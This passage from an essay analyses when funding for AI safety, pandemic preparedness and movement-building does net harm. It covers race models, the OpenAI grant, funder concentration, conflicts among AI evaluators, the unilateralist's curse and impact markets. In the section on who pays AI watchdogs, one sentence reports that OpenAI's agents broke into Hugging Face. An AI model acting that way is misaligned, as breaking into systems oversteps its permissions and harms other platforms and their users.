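As with the single lab, this changes when the technology reaches a limit. Suppose neither company can raise its performance above 5. They reach that limit when *S* is 10, with the risk still at 63 per cent. Doubling *S* to 20 then cuts the risk to 39 per cent, and doubling it again cuts it to 22 per cent. Modeling Cooperation concludes from the original model that a modest safety improvement helps most when companies are reckless, because reckless companies are already at the limit of what they can build, while cautious ones can respond by taking more risk.

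In the model by Trager and his colleagues, a safety improvement raises total risk only if it works at every level of performance and one particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers both assumptions restrictive and thinks the combination is highly unlikely in practice. But competition can easily cancel some or all of the improvement's benefit. On this model, a funder of safety research has more reason to fear wasting money than doing net harm.

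Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress can even encourage restraint. In their model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed. There is no risk while neither company gets ahead of safety knowledge. If either does, both face a chance of a disaster that would end their profits for good.

Suppose two companies' profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both race at full speed, and getting ahead of safety knowledge brings a constant yearly risk. If safety knowledge advances at half of full speed, the companies do better by keeping pace with it whenever that risk exceeds 5 per cent a year. If it advances at 80 per cent of full speed, they give up less growth by keeping pace, and prefer to do so once the risk exceeds 2 per cent. Each may still race because it expects the other to, and Fudenberg and Koh show that this can happen even when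 safety knowledge advances very quickly.

In the same model, a new safeguard can increase risk. If safety again advances at half of full speed and the danger of getting ahead is 6 per cent a year, restraint is more profitable than racing. A safeguard that halves the danger to 3 per cent makes racing more profitable, so companies that were running no risk may start running a 3 per cent risk every year. A funder should therefore prefer research that lets developers safely build more capable systems to research that only makes reckless development less deadly.

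### Money and attention that bring in rivals

In the simplified example, a third company raises the risk from 63 to 86 per cent, and a fourth raises it to 95. These numbers are extreme because nothing in the example limits performance, but other work also suggests that competition makes development less safe. In a model summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing an industry among more companies shifts its resources towards speed. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind leads to less safe development, though its review of earlier experiments cautions that the influence of competition depends on the context. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less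 careful one.

A funder who helps a responsible newcomer enter the race may thus make everyone else hurry. Strengthening an existing developer could have a better effect. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that if each further gain in capability is worth less to a developer than the last, a more powerful developer will spend more on safety. But advances spread quickly between AI companies through products, new hires, conversations and hacking, so rivals soon benefit from whatever the funder paid for.

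Cheap computing can have a similar effect. According to *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, making computing more expensive tends to improve safety if safety work takes a growing share of computing as systems become more capable. In that case, a general subsidy for computing would reduce safety. A funder can limit this danger by paying only for computing that safety researchers use.

Publicity is harder to direct, because investors also hear a campaign's warnings that AI will be enormously powerful. The LTFF grantmaker who worried about RLHF suspected that safety research and the publicity around it had made AI seem more exciting, or less sinister, than it otherwise would have.

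### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) describes a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit founded in 2015. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversaw its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected this partnership to do more good than the money. Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main donors, acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work at the time went into advancing the state of the art in AI. The funder therefore knew it was supporting a developer of AI capabilities, and was hoping to influence how that developer behaved.

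Critics objected to the grant at once. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Hoffman argued that OpenAI drew attention and money away from groups working directly on aligning superintelligence. In a second post, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, he suggested that OpenAI's real gain was the endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

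It is hard to establish how much the money mattered. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, which implies total spending of around $32 million. The grant's $10 million a year would have covered nearly a third of that. But a defender in the forum thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* denied that OpenAI had needed it, saying that Altman would have loved to have Open Philanthropy on board but would not have minded a refusal. The defender thought that without the grant OpenAI would still have existed, and would probably have looked for outside investors and created its for-profit company sooner. Another forum user replied that Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 only because OpenAI had achieved enough by then, and that a poorer OpenAI might have run out of money first.

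If the defender is right, the money did little harm but gained little except the board seat, so the case for the grant depends on what Karnofsky achieved on the board. The defender wrote that Karnofsky pressed the other leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but admitted that such influence is hard to trace. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. In November 2023 the remaining directors dismissed Altman, but he returned within days and most of them lost their seats.

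Open Philanthropy had planned to review thoroughly, after three years, whether OpenAI was reducing the risks from AI. A forum user later searched for a published review and found none. Discussing the grant in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (excerpted in *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*), Karnofsky acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has made the world worse by advancing and hyping AI. He agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but said OpenAI had also done good things and set important precedents.

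The public evidence does not settle whether the grant did more good than harm. It does show a mismatch in the plan, because the funder's influence lasted about four years, while any progress that its money or endorsement brought forward was permanent.

### A search for dangerous viruses

A similar dispute arose over DEEP VZN, a programme meant to prepare for the next pandemic. USAID, then the American government's foreign aid agency, announced it in October 2021 and planned to spend $125 million on it over five years. Teams led by Washington State University would look for unknown animal viruses in up to twelve countries and work out which ones might threaten people.

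Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was among those who thought such work could cause a pandemic. If scientists publish a reliable list of the viruses most likely to spread among people, they also inform anyone who wants to start an outbreak, and nobody can withdraw the list. Supporters replied that animal viruses infect people naturally all the time, and that countries can watch for a threat better if they know about it. USAID ended the programme in 2023, after officials raised safety concerns, as David Willman reported in the *BMJ* that September.

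The cancellation does not prove that the programme would have done net harm. That depends on how often the list would have stopped a natural outbreak and how often it would have helped an attacker, and nobody has good figures for either. The timing seems to favour attackers, though, because they could use the information as soon as it appears, while a warning about a virus that has not yet infected anyone helps only if somebody then spends years developing a vaccine or test. Differential development suggests spending the $125 million instead on better air filters, protective equipment and monitoring of unexplained illness. These would help against both natural and deliberate outbreaks, and they don't require a list of dangerous viruses.

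### Whether the safety movement sped AI up

Some people accuse the whole longtermist movement of speeding up dangerous technology. In 2023 a potential donor told the LTFF that they would have given it $300,000 to $400,000 that day if they had not feared that AI safety was really a front for advancing AI. The grantmaker who had doubts about RLHF replied that the longtermist community was very likely responsible for some of the past decade's worst accelerations of AI. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg founded DeepMind partly because they cared about safety, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, introduced them to their first funder, Peter Thiel. The grantmaker saw a strong case that people who think this way had made the world better, but also a strong case that they had made it worse, and doubted that any longtermist project had more than a 60 or 70 per cent chance of turning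 out well.

Such odds average out over many grants if the results are independent. If each of 100 independent grants has a 60 per cent chance of doing one unit of good and a 40 per cent chance of doing one unit of harm, the total is positive about 97 per cent of the time. But if all 100 depend on the same belief about AI, they may succeed or fail together, and the chance of a positive total would stay at 60 per cent. The grantmaker thought the truth was somewhere between these two cases, and that a few very good or very bad grants might outweigh the rest.

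Critics of the movement complain mainly that it made AI arrive sooner, when even a year's delay would have given researchers and governments more time. Defenders often reply that AI was coming anyway. This is plausible because the commercial rewards are so large, but it doesn't address the timing. A better reply is that without the movement, capabilities would have advanced almost as fast and safety research would hardly have existed.

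Others argue that developers who worry about safety have changed AI for the better. They can point to September 2026, when the heads of leading companies and more than 1,300 computer scientists called for a slower pace. Fudenberg and Koh note critics' warnings that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already ahead. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence that these work in the long term. A company gives up little by calling for restraint, and the argument would be much stronger if the companies slowed down.

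The two defences are also in tension. If safety-minded founders barely affected the course of AI, they cannot have improved it much, and any influence large enough to improve it a great deal was also large enough to have sped it up. The movement's critics have a similar difficulty, because they must explain how a few introductions and grants mattered so much in an industry that many others wanted to enter.

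### What to ask about a proposal

A funder can put the following questions to an applicant and to an independent expert on the risky technology.

1. By how many weeks or months would the project bring the safety benefit forward, and by how many would it bring the danger forward?
2. Would a company pay for this work because it improves a product?
3. Would the project make a system safer that people already use, or would it remove the fear that keeps a more dangerous one off the market?
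4. If developers became less afraid, how much more risk could they take, and would anything stop them?
5. Would the money or publicity create another competitor, or convince existing ones that they are falling behind?
6. If the grant is supposed to buy influence, what decisions could the funder change, and for how long?
7. Who decides what to publish, and can that person withhold a result after the funder has paid for it?
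8. Could the same money buy protection that does not require anyone to advance the dangerous technology?

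## Harm to the field that the money is meant to build

Money for a young field changes who works in it, sometimes for the worse. In the *Long-Term Future Fund* thread, Adam Gleave said that a community's first members have a large effect on who joins later, because people tend to recruit others like themselves. He assumed when he ran student groups that bigger was always better, but by 2020 he opposed movement-building that added people at the expense of quality or diversity. He suspected that academic fields work the same way. Machine learning and statistics are closely related but turned out very differently, which he took as some evidence that the founders' culture lasts.

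Asya Bergal argued that even with unlimited money, the fund should not pay for every project whose direct effect was good, because a field that wants to attract people who do excellent work should mostly fund excellent work. She said this hardly affected her decisions while the fund was short of money, but she would have to think about it more if the fund became much richer.

### Whether weaker recruits do harm

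A field might have 100 members, 60 of whom are careful, meaning they check their work and think about how it could go wrong. A grant brings in 100 more, of whom only 30 are careful, so the careful share falls from 60 to 45 per cent. If Gleave is right, the lower share will persist as the field grows. But if the field then triples, it will have 270 careful members, compared with 180 if it had tripled without the grant. A lower share of careful members therefore doesn't by itself make the grant harmful.

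For the grant to do net harm, the careless members would also have to do more harm than the careful ones do good. If each careful member does one unit of good and each careless one does *h* units of harm, the grant adds 30 − 70*h* units of good, which is negative when *h* is above 0.43. Tripling the field triples both terms, so later growth doesn't change the threshold.

Careful people may also avoid a field where most members are careless. In the smaller field, each of the 60 careful members brings in two others, making 180 in total. If each of the 90 in the larger field brings in only one, the total is also 180. The grant would therefore reduce the number of careful people only if it cut each careful member's recruiting by more than half. That seems possible in a community small enough for everyone to meet at the same conference, but less likely in a large field, where careful people can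 choose their own colleagues.

Newcomers may also want different things from existing members. The EA Forum's *Value of movement growth* describes the risk that a rapid influx of people with particular priorities slowly redirects a whole movement. This does harm if the new priorities are worse than the old ones, but existing members are not well placed to judge whether they are.

Norms are a stronger reason to care about the average, because a field makes some decisions only once, such as which papers to accept for its main conference. If the organisers choose three referees at random, careful referees are in the majority 65 per cent of the time in the smaller field, but only 43 per cent of the time in the larger one, even though it has more careful members in total. But organisers rarely choose at random, and if they know whose work is good, they have more good referees to choose from in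 the larger field. A funder who worries about norms could pay for better selection instead of limiting growth.

Good work also becomes harder to find. If every member writes the same number of papers, a newcomer who reads 60 at random will find an average of 36 careful ones in the smaller field and 27 in the larger, even though the larger field produces more careful papers in total.

### What happens when a field gets crowded

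In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) looked for the effects of crowding in 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014 and the 1.8 billion citations between them. They sorted the papers into 241 subjects and measured each subject's size by the number of papers published in it each year. They expected large subjects to absorb new ideas slowly, for two reasons. First, overloaded readers and referees judge a new paper by its relation to famous ones, so authors stay close to famous work. Second, when too many new ideas arrive at once, none holds people's attention long enough to spread.

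The data fitted these expectations. The ranking of a subject's 50 most-cited papers changes less from year to year when the subject produces more papers. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next is 0.25 when a subject produces 1,000 papers a year, and 0.74 when it produces 100,000. In electrical engineering, the top 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations when the subject produced 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 per cent when it produced 100,000.

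New papers also became less disruptive. A paper counts as disruptive if later authors tend to cite it without citing the work it built on. The table gives the share of papers that were disruptive at all and the share that ranked in the top 5 per cent for disruptiveness. The last column is the second share multiplied by the number of papers.

| Papers a year | Disruptive | Highly disruptive | Number of highly disruptive papers |
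|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

The last column makes the finding less alarming. A subject with a hundred times as many papers has about seven times as many highly disruptive ones, even though their share falls from one in 11 to one in 167. On these numbers, a funder who pays for more papers in a crowded field will waste much of the money but do no net harm.

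Size may not be the main cause either. Large subjects tend to be old, and an old subject may have settled on a sound set of ideas. Chu and Evans therefore compare each subject with itself over time, adjusting for the calendar year, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*. In that comparison, a tenfold increase in papers raises the correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. A hundredfold increase would raise it by 0.18, little more than a third of the gap between 0.25 and 0.74.

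Chu and Evans acknowledge that they cannot rule out other causes, and that a field may progress while its most-cited papers stay the same. For example, few people would call molecular biology stagnant, though its most-cited paper every year since 1982 has been a 1976 paper describing a way to measure protein.

The supplement also contains some evidence against Gleave's view that early culture lasts. In electrical engineering, whether researchers cited the most famous work depended 16 to 30 times as much on the field's size when they published as on its size when they started their careers. Researchers who had trained in a small field changed their citing habits as it grew. Citing is only one habit, and a field's founders may influence it in ways this comparison cannot detect. But if other habits change as easily, a field could recover from a weak intake by changing what it rewards. Chu and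 Evans recommend rewarding fewer, deeper papers and giving more space in the leading journals to work that owes less to the famous papers.

### Recruits gained and supporters lost

A bad reputation may be harder to repair. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *How valuable is movement growth?*, describes people by how much they know about a movement and how favourable they are towards it. What he calls publicity makes more people aware of the movement. Advocacy reaches fewer people but improves their opinion of it. If the movement will eventually reach a certain size anyway, recruiting people now only brings that day forward, and the benefit is

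(eventual size − current size) × time gained.

If a movement of 10,000 people gains ten a day and will end up with 100,000, finding ten extra recruits puts its growth one day ahead. That adds 90,000 person-days of work, or about 25 years of work for each extra recruit.

The answer can be very different if publicity also puts people off. Cotton-Barratt imagines a movement of 10,000 that will grow to a million, and a controversial project that brings in 300 people but permanently reduces the pool of interested people by 1 per cent. The project brings growth forward by a month, which by his formula is worth about 81,000 years of work. But when the movement stops growing, it will be 10,000 people short, and over the next twenty years it will lose 200,000 years of work. A funder who counted recruits would still judge the project a success, because 1 per cent of the movement's current size is only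 100 people.

Whether publicity does net harm depends heavily on how far ahead the funder looks. If the movement keeps growing by ten people a day, the 300 early recruits outweigh the lost 1 per cent for the first eleven years. A donor who expects AI to transform the world within a decade can therefore tolerate more controversy than one who is building a movement for the rest of the century. Cotton-Barratt similarly argues that publicity looks better when early work matters much more than later work.

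In a foreword from 2017, he added that large movements spend more effort on coordination and that some people can contribute far more than others. For some problems, the ideal community might be quite small. He had argued in the original article that a shortage of credible work was holding back interest in existential risk, so doing good work might be the best way to attract people. Bergal similarly thought it possible that projects labelled as movement-building were worse at building a movement than good research was, and that some might do net harm.

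### Weak teams and failed first attempts

Some roles have room for only one team, such as running a field's main conference and perhaps advising a ministry. Suppose a grant lets a weak team take such a role now and do 4 units of good a year, keeping out a better team that might have started in two years and done 10 units a year. Over ten years, the weak team produces 40 units and the better team would have produced 80. The grant does net harm if the better team had more than a 50 per cent chance of appearing.

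Bergal thought such cases were fairly rare. In this example, there would be no harm if funders replaced weak teams as routinely as Gooen said companies do. If the better team took over after two years, the two teams would produce 88 units in total, more than if the funder had waited. But a funder, unlike a company's managers, can only stop paying, and the weak team may keep the mailing list, the name and the officials' trust. The funder could agree with the team at the start that the grant lasts two years and that any successor gets the contacts.

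A failed first attempt can do similar damage even if the team disbands at once. A school programme might have a 30 per cent chance of success if it starts now, or 60 per cent after two years of preparation. If parents would refuse a second attempt after a failure, starting now halves the chance of success. If they would forget the failure, the team can start now and try again later, which gives a 72 per cent chance that one of the attempts works. Starting now is better as long as the second attempt would still have at least a 43 per cent chance of success after a failure.

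Gleave thought that first impressions matter a great deal when a movement reaches a new country, and that even translating a book could go wrong. Many languages do not distinguish between "safety" and "security", so readers of a careless translation might think that AI safety is mainly about hackers.

Still, a field would learn very little if nobody in it dared to fail. One contributor to the thread, who admitted having caused harm by mistake, encouraged people to try risky projects if they thought about the dangers, listened to criticism and checked their plans with others in the field. The contributor believed that the fund rejected people for taking risks without precautions, and that taking risks carefully might even improve their chances of getting funded.

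When one funder pays for almost everything, a team that loses its grant has no other source of money. This makes weak teams easiest to replace, but it also means that good teams can't find other funding if they lose their grants.

### When the money comes from one place

The FTX Future Fund showed how quickly a field can come to rely on one donor. Its money came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried. According to the EA Forum's *Future Fund* page, the fund opened in February 2022 and planned to distribute between $100 million and $1 billion by the end of the year. When FTX collapsed that November, the fund had made grants worth about $100 million, roughly eleven times what the Long-Term Future Fund granted in the year to March 2023. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reports that the fund's staff resigned in an open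 letter the week of the collapse. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote in it that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023.

A funder that promises a grant and then doesn't pay it can leave the grantee worse off than if it had promised nothing. A person may have quit a job to take the grant, and a charity may have turned down another donor because it no longer seemed to need the money.

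Reliance on a donor can also keep people quiet. In the comments under the resignation letter, someone from Lightcone, one of the fund's grantees, recalled privately warning many people that Bankman-Fried had a reputation for dishonesty. The commenter said little in public, and almost everyone who had shared such concerns with them seemed afraid that Bankman-Fried would retaliate. Lightcone took his money anyway, partly because this left other funders more to spend on everyone else, but it chose a different funder for a property loan to avoid a long entanglement with FTX.

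A commenter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, suggested that grantees publicly state any doubts about a funder when they accept its money. MIRI had often criticised Open Philanthropy, by far its largest funder, and the commenter did not think this had made further grants less likely. This is encouraging, but it is one group's experience, and groups that lost their funding for speaking out may have closed without reporting it.

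Having several funders is safer if they don't all think alike. Suppose a group wants to publish a critical report and expects each donor to have a 10 per cent chance of withdrawing. With a single donor, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing all its income. With ten equal donors who decide independently, the average loss is the same, but the chance of losing at least half its income is below 0.2 per cent. If all ten follow the same adviser or own shares in the same company, that chance may be close to 10 per cent.

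Some well-known AI safety groups still get most of their large grants from one source. MATS, which trains new researchers, lists about $20 million in cash donations from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures in 2025 on its *Financial Transparency* page, compared with $450,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone on its *Support us* page.

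New donors from Anthropic may add less independence than their number suggests. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* found that nearly 30 of the company's employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined. *Transformer* discloses that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder, so some of the journalism about this money also depends on Coefficient Giving.

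### Who pays the people who check AI companies

Dependence matters most for groups whose job is to find fault. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate. According to TNW, the chief scientist of Redwood Research and two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Redwood's large grant from Coefficient Giving had helped make that possible.

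In a September post, the writer Kevin Bass accused METR of being on Anthropic's payroll. Bass (2026) argued that Dustin Moskovitz had put Anthropic shares into his foundation, that this foundation pays for most of the AI safety movement, and that METR and the groups behind it therefore cannot let Anthropic fail. He also said the same money pays for journalism about the dangers of AI, so the warnings increase as Anthropic gets richer, whatever the facts. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* put the post's views at nearly five million but did not check whether Bass's claims were true.

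The shares are valuable enough to create a conflict of interest. Protos cites a *Forbes* estimate that the donated stake was at most 0.8 per cent of Anthropic, which would have been worth $7.7 billion at the company's May valuation. A finding that cut that valuation by 5 per cent would cost the foundation up to $390 million, more than Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in all of 2025. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in the foundation and bring him no personal benefit. That answers an accusation of greed, but the people who run a foundation can also want it to have more money to give away.

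Bass's link between the shares and METR is much weaker. METR names many of its donors, including The Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences and The Pew Charitable Trusts, but neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving is among those it names. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. METR may still depend indirectly on the shares, since a few of its donors belong to the same movement and may share the movement's other sources of money, but that would be a much weaker tie than being on Anthropic's payroll.

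METR's rules on donations used to be looser. Barnes, METR's founder, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, apart from senior decision-makers, as long as such donations made up less than half of its funding. She admitted that METR was not immune from conflicting incentives, and said that fundraising limited its hiring to some degree because AI companies were offering such high pay. The stricter rule therefore gives up money that could help with hiring, although METR seems able to manage without it. It raised $71 million in six months, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. A less famous watchdog might have to choose between staying independent and hiring good staff.

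METR also needs things other than money from the companies it evaluates. El Destape notes that these companies give METR free access to their models, and that several METR staff used to work for them. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. This protects METR's ability to report what it has seen, but would not help much if Anthropic ended the arrangement.

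The same month, METR questioned the methods behind Anthropic's report on the risks from its models but agreed that the risk was low, as the blogger thezvi recorded in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. An evaluator that could not risk hurting Anthropic would have had little reason to question the methods. METR's criticism therefore counts against Bass's claim, though a finding that delayed a profitable product would be a much harder test. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes a bitter split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it, which also fits poorly with the idea of a single network protecting the company.

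Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving defends philanthropic funding for this work. According to TNW, he argues that governments move too slowly, AI companies should not regulate themselves, and the American and British governments' AI safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff. He also denies that Coefficient Giving is "the Anthropic Foundation", and most of the money it has directed so far came from Facebook shares. His defence is strong if the alternative is no outside scrutiny, but weaker if a watchdog the public distrusts replaces one it would believe, which would be a case of Bergal's occupied role.

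TNW raises a different worry, that the budget for scrutinising AI will rise and fall with the share prices of AI companies, so a crash would cut the budget just as the need for scrutiny grew. It is doubtful that the need would grow, because a crash might mean that AI was advancing more slowly than investors had expected. In a boom, the budget would grow along with the danger, which is roughly what a funder should want. The bad case is a crash that leaves dangerous systems in use while the groups that test them lay off staff. Funders could prepare for it by selling some of their AI shares early and paying these groups several years in advance.

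## Deciding when several funders can act alone

Suppose a team applies to five funders for $1 million to publish a detailed list of animal viruses that could spread among people. Four refuse because they decide the list would help attackers more than defenders, but the fifth disagrees and funds it. The four refusals don't prevent publication, because one grant is enough.

When several well-meaning people can each take an action alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone, so harmful actions happen too often. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm,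 but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

### How the risk grows with the number of funders

Let *V* be the true value of a harmful project, so *V* is negative. Each of *N* funders estimates *V* with an independent error and makes the grant if the estimate is above zero, which happens when the error is larger than −*V*. If *F*(*x*) is the chance of an error below *x*, the chance that a given funder gets it wrong is

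*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*).

All *N* funders refuse with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one pays is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose *V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single funder then makes the harmful grant 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one funder makes it is 29 per cent with two funders, 58 per cent with five and 82 per cent with ten.

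The problem comes from letting the highest estimate decide, even though none of these funders is selfish and their errors average zero. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts by comparing this to an auction, where the winner may have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less. The optimizer's curse is similar, but it involves one funder comparing many projects rather than many funders judging the same one.

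The model assumes that any funder can pay for the whole project. If the project needs money from three of the five funders, it goes ahead only 3 per cent of the time, because three have to make the same mistake. The curse therefore matters most for projects that a single funder can easily afford.

### Shared information and shared mistakes

If the five funders average their estimates before deciding, their errors partly cancel. The average has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.45, and it exceeds zero only 1.3 per cent of the time.

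When funders make the same mistakes, they suffer less from the curse but also gain much less from discussion. If five funders all repeat one adviser's estimate, they act as one funder, and the harmful project goes ahead 16 per cent of the time whether or not they talk. If half the variance of each funder's error comes from a source they all share, the chance that at least one acts alone is 41 per cent, compared with 58 per cent when their errors are independent. Averaging their estimates then reduces the chance that the project goes ahead only to 10 per cent.

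Sharing information has other limits. Bostrom and colleagues note that funders may not know who else is considering a project, that people often still disagree after hearing the same facts, and that the information may be dangerous. A biologist explaining why the virus list should stay secret might have to name some of the viruses. Grantmakers can also be reluctant to criticise people in public. In the *Long-Term Future Fund* thread, Jonas Vollmer, the head of EA Funds, said that some of the fund's April 2019 grants had not been good, but declined to identify them in case this hurt the grantees. Funders are more likely to exchange such judgements privately.

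### Comparing the remedies

The table applies several rules to five funders with independent errors. The harmful project's true value is −1 and the good project's is +1.

| Rule | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each funder decides alone | 58% | 99.99% |
| One chosen funder decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| Each funder raises its own bar to 1.13 | 8% | 95% |
| The funders take a majority vote | 3% | 97% |
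| The funders average their estimates | 1% | 99% |
| Any funder can veto the project | 0.01% | 42% |

A funder can set a higher bar for funding without consulting the others. Its decision matters only if all the others refuse, so it should ask what the project would be worth in that case. Suppose the true values of such projects are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the funder's own estimate is +1. On its own, that estimate implies an average true value of +0.5. If the funder also knew that four others had all estimated values below zero, the average would fall to −0.54, and the funder should refuse.

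Bostrom and colleagues calculate that two funders in this position should each require an estimate of at least 0.54, and four should each require 1. The same method gives 1.13 for five. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do such calculations well, since real estimates are rarely single numbers and a funder may have to guess how many others are considering the project. But a funder who knows that several competent people have turned a project down can still demand stronger evidence than usual.

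A majority vote does nearly as well as averaging and limits the influence of any one wild estimate. Deciding who should vote is harder. A vote among those able to act may favour action, because people who thought the idea was bad may never have acquired the means to carry it out. For example, a foundation that avoids virus research because of its dangers would probably not be asked to vote on the virus list. Bostrom and colleagues also question whether anyone who intends to go ahead whatever the result should get a vote.

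Where a vote is impractical, a funder can predict how the others would vote and act on that prediction, or defer to an existing law or institution. Scientists have sometimes created the institution they needed. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

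### When one refusal is enough

Giving each of the five funders a veto creates the opposite problem to the curse, because the most pessimistic funder decides and blocks a good project 58 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the United Nations Security Council as an example, since any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. In the simple model, a veto does better than a majority vote only if harmful proposals outnumber equally large good ones by about 18 to one.

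Funders can create a veto by accident. If each one turns down whatever another has rejected, a good project may never get funding after its first refusal. The funders would all be repeating one judgement, though they might think they were learning from one another.

General conformity can also block unusual projects. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access presumably opposed a leak, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. In the LTFF thread, one manager suggested giving Ellsberg a prize of perhaps $5 million for his lifetime achievements, so at least one manager of a cautious fund wanted to reward acting alone.

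*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues in the original paper that the historical record does not clearly favour conformity. They suggest that people may remember successful rebels better than failed ones. They also argue that earlier societies strongly discouraged independent thinking, so the curse may have pushed them closer to the right amount of it, whereas scientists now win prizes for being first. That is plausible for science, but a young charity that depends on one large funder may still face strong pressure to conform. A commenter on *Issues with centralised grantmaking* says that the bad projects independent funders let through must be weighed against the good ones a central funder misses, and that it isn't obvious which loss is larger.

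In 2020 a prospective donor told the Long-Term Future Fund that it took too few risks, especially on people its managers didn't know well. Another participant worried that nearly all its recent grants looked sensible at first glance, which suggested it was passing over projects whose merits were harder to see. One manager agreed that pressure towards safer grants had greatly reduced the fund's expected value. Adam Gleave told the donor that the fund heard about twice as many complaints about taking too much risk as about taking too little, but that the people who complained might not be typical donors.

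Concern about the curse probably explains only a small part of this caution. Gleave estimated that the fund's efforts to avoid the curse affected less than 10 per cent of its decisions, with a higher share in community building, biosecurity and policy.

Vollmer thought the fund might be slightly too risk-averse, but defended its practice of averaging managers' scores. Averaging lets the fund support a project that one manager is enthusiastic about and the others are lukewarm on. Scores of +5, +2, +2, +2 and +2, for example, average 2.6 and pass the threshold of 2.5, although a majority of managers would have voted no. A strong warning still counts heavily, because if one manager fears serious harm and scores a project at −5, the other four must average almost 4.4 for it to pass.

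### Markets that pay later for proven impact

Some people want to leave the early judgement to investors. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets* compares the idea to venture capital for charity. Someone with a plan sells shares in it, called impact certificates, to investors who hope to profit. If the plan succeeds, an altruistic funder buys the certificates, which repays the investors. The team at Impact Markets, which launched a small marketplace for certificates, argued that a funder who expects one grantee in ten to succeed would have a tenth as much work.

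Ofer and Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, point out a serious flaw in these markets. The certificates of a disastrous project are worth nothing, like those of a project that had no effect, so investors profit if a project succeeds but lose nothing extra if it does harm.

Suppose a project costs $50,000 and has three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Chance | Effect on the world | Payment to investors |
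|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 10% | +$1 million | $1 million |
| No effect | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Disaster | 10% | −$3 million | 0 |
| Average | | −$200,000 | $100,000 |

The unilateralist's curse requires at least one funder to misjudge a project. With impact certificates, investors could have a reason to fund a project even if everybody agreed that it does net harm. For example, they can expect a profit of $50,000 on a project that does $200,000 of harm on average, before counting its cost.

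Defenders reply that ordinary business has the same weakness, since shareholders in a limited company can lose only what they invested. Impact Markets adds that prizes, another way for funders to spend large sums, also reward lucky gambles but have not routinely caused catastrophes. But a harmful start-up often loses customers or gets sued before it grows. Lawsuits may not be possible after the worst disasters, and a list of dangerous viruses can do permanent damage on the day it is published.

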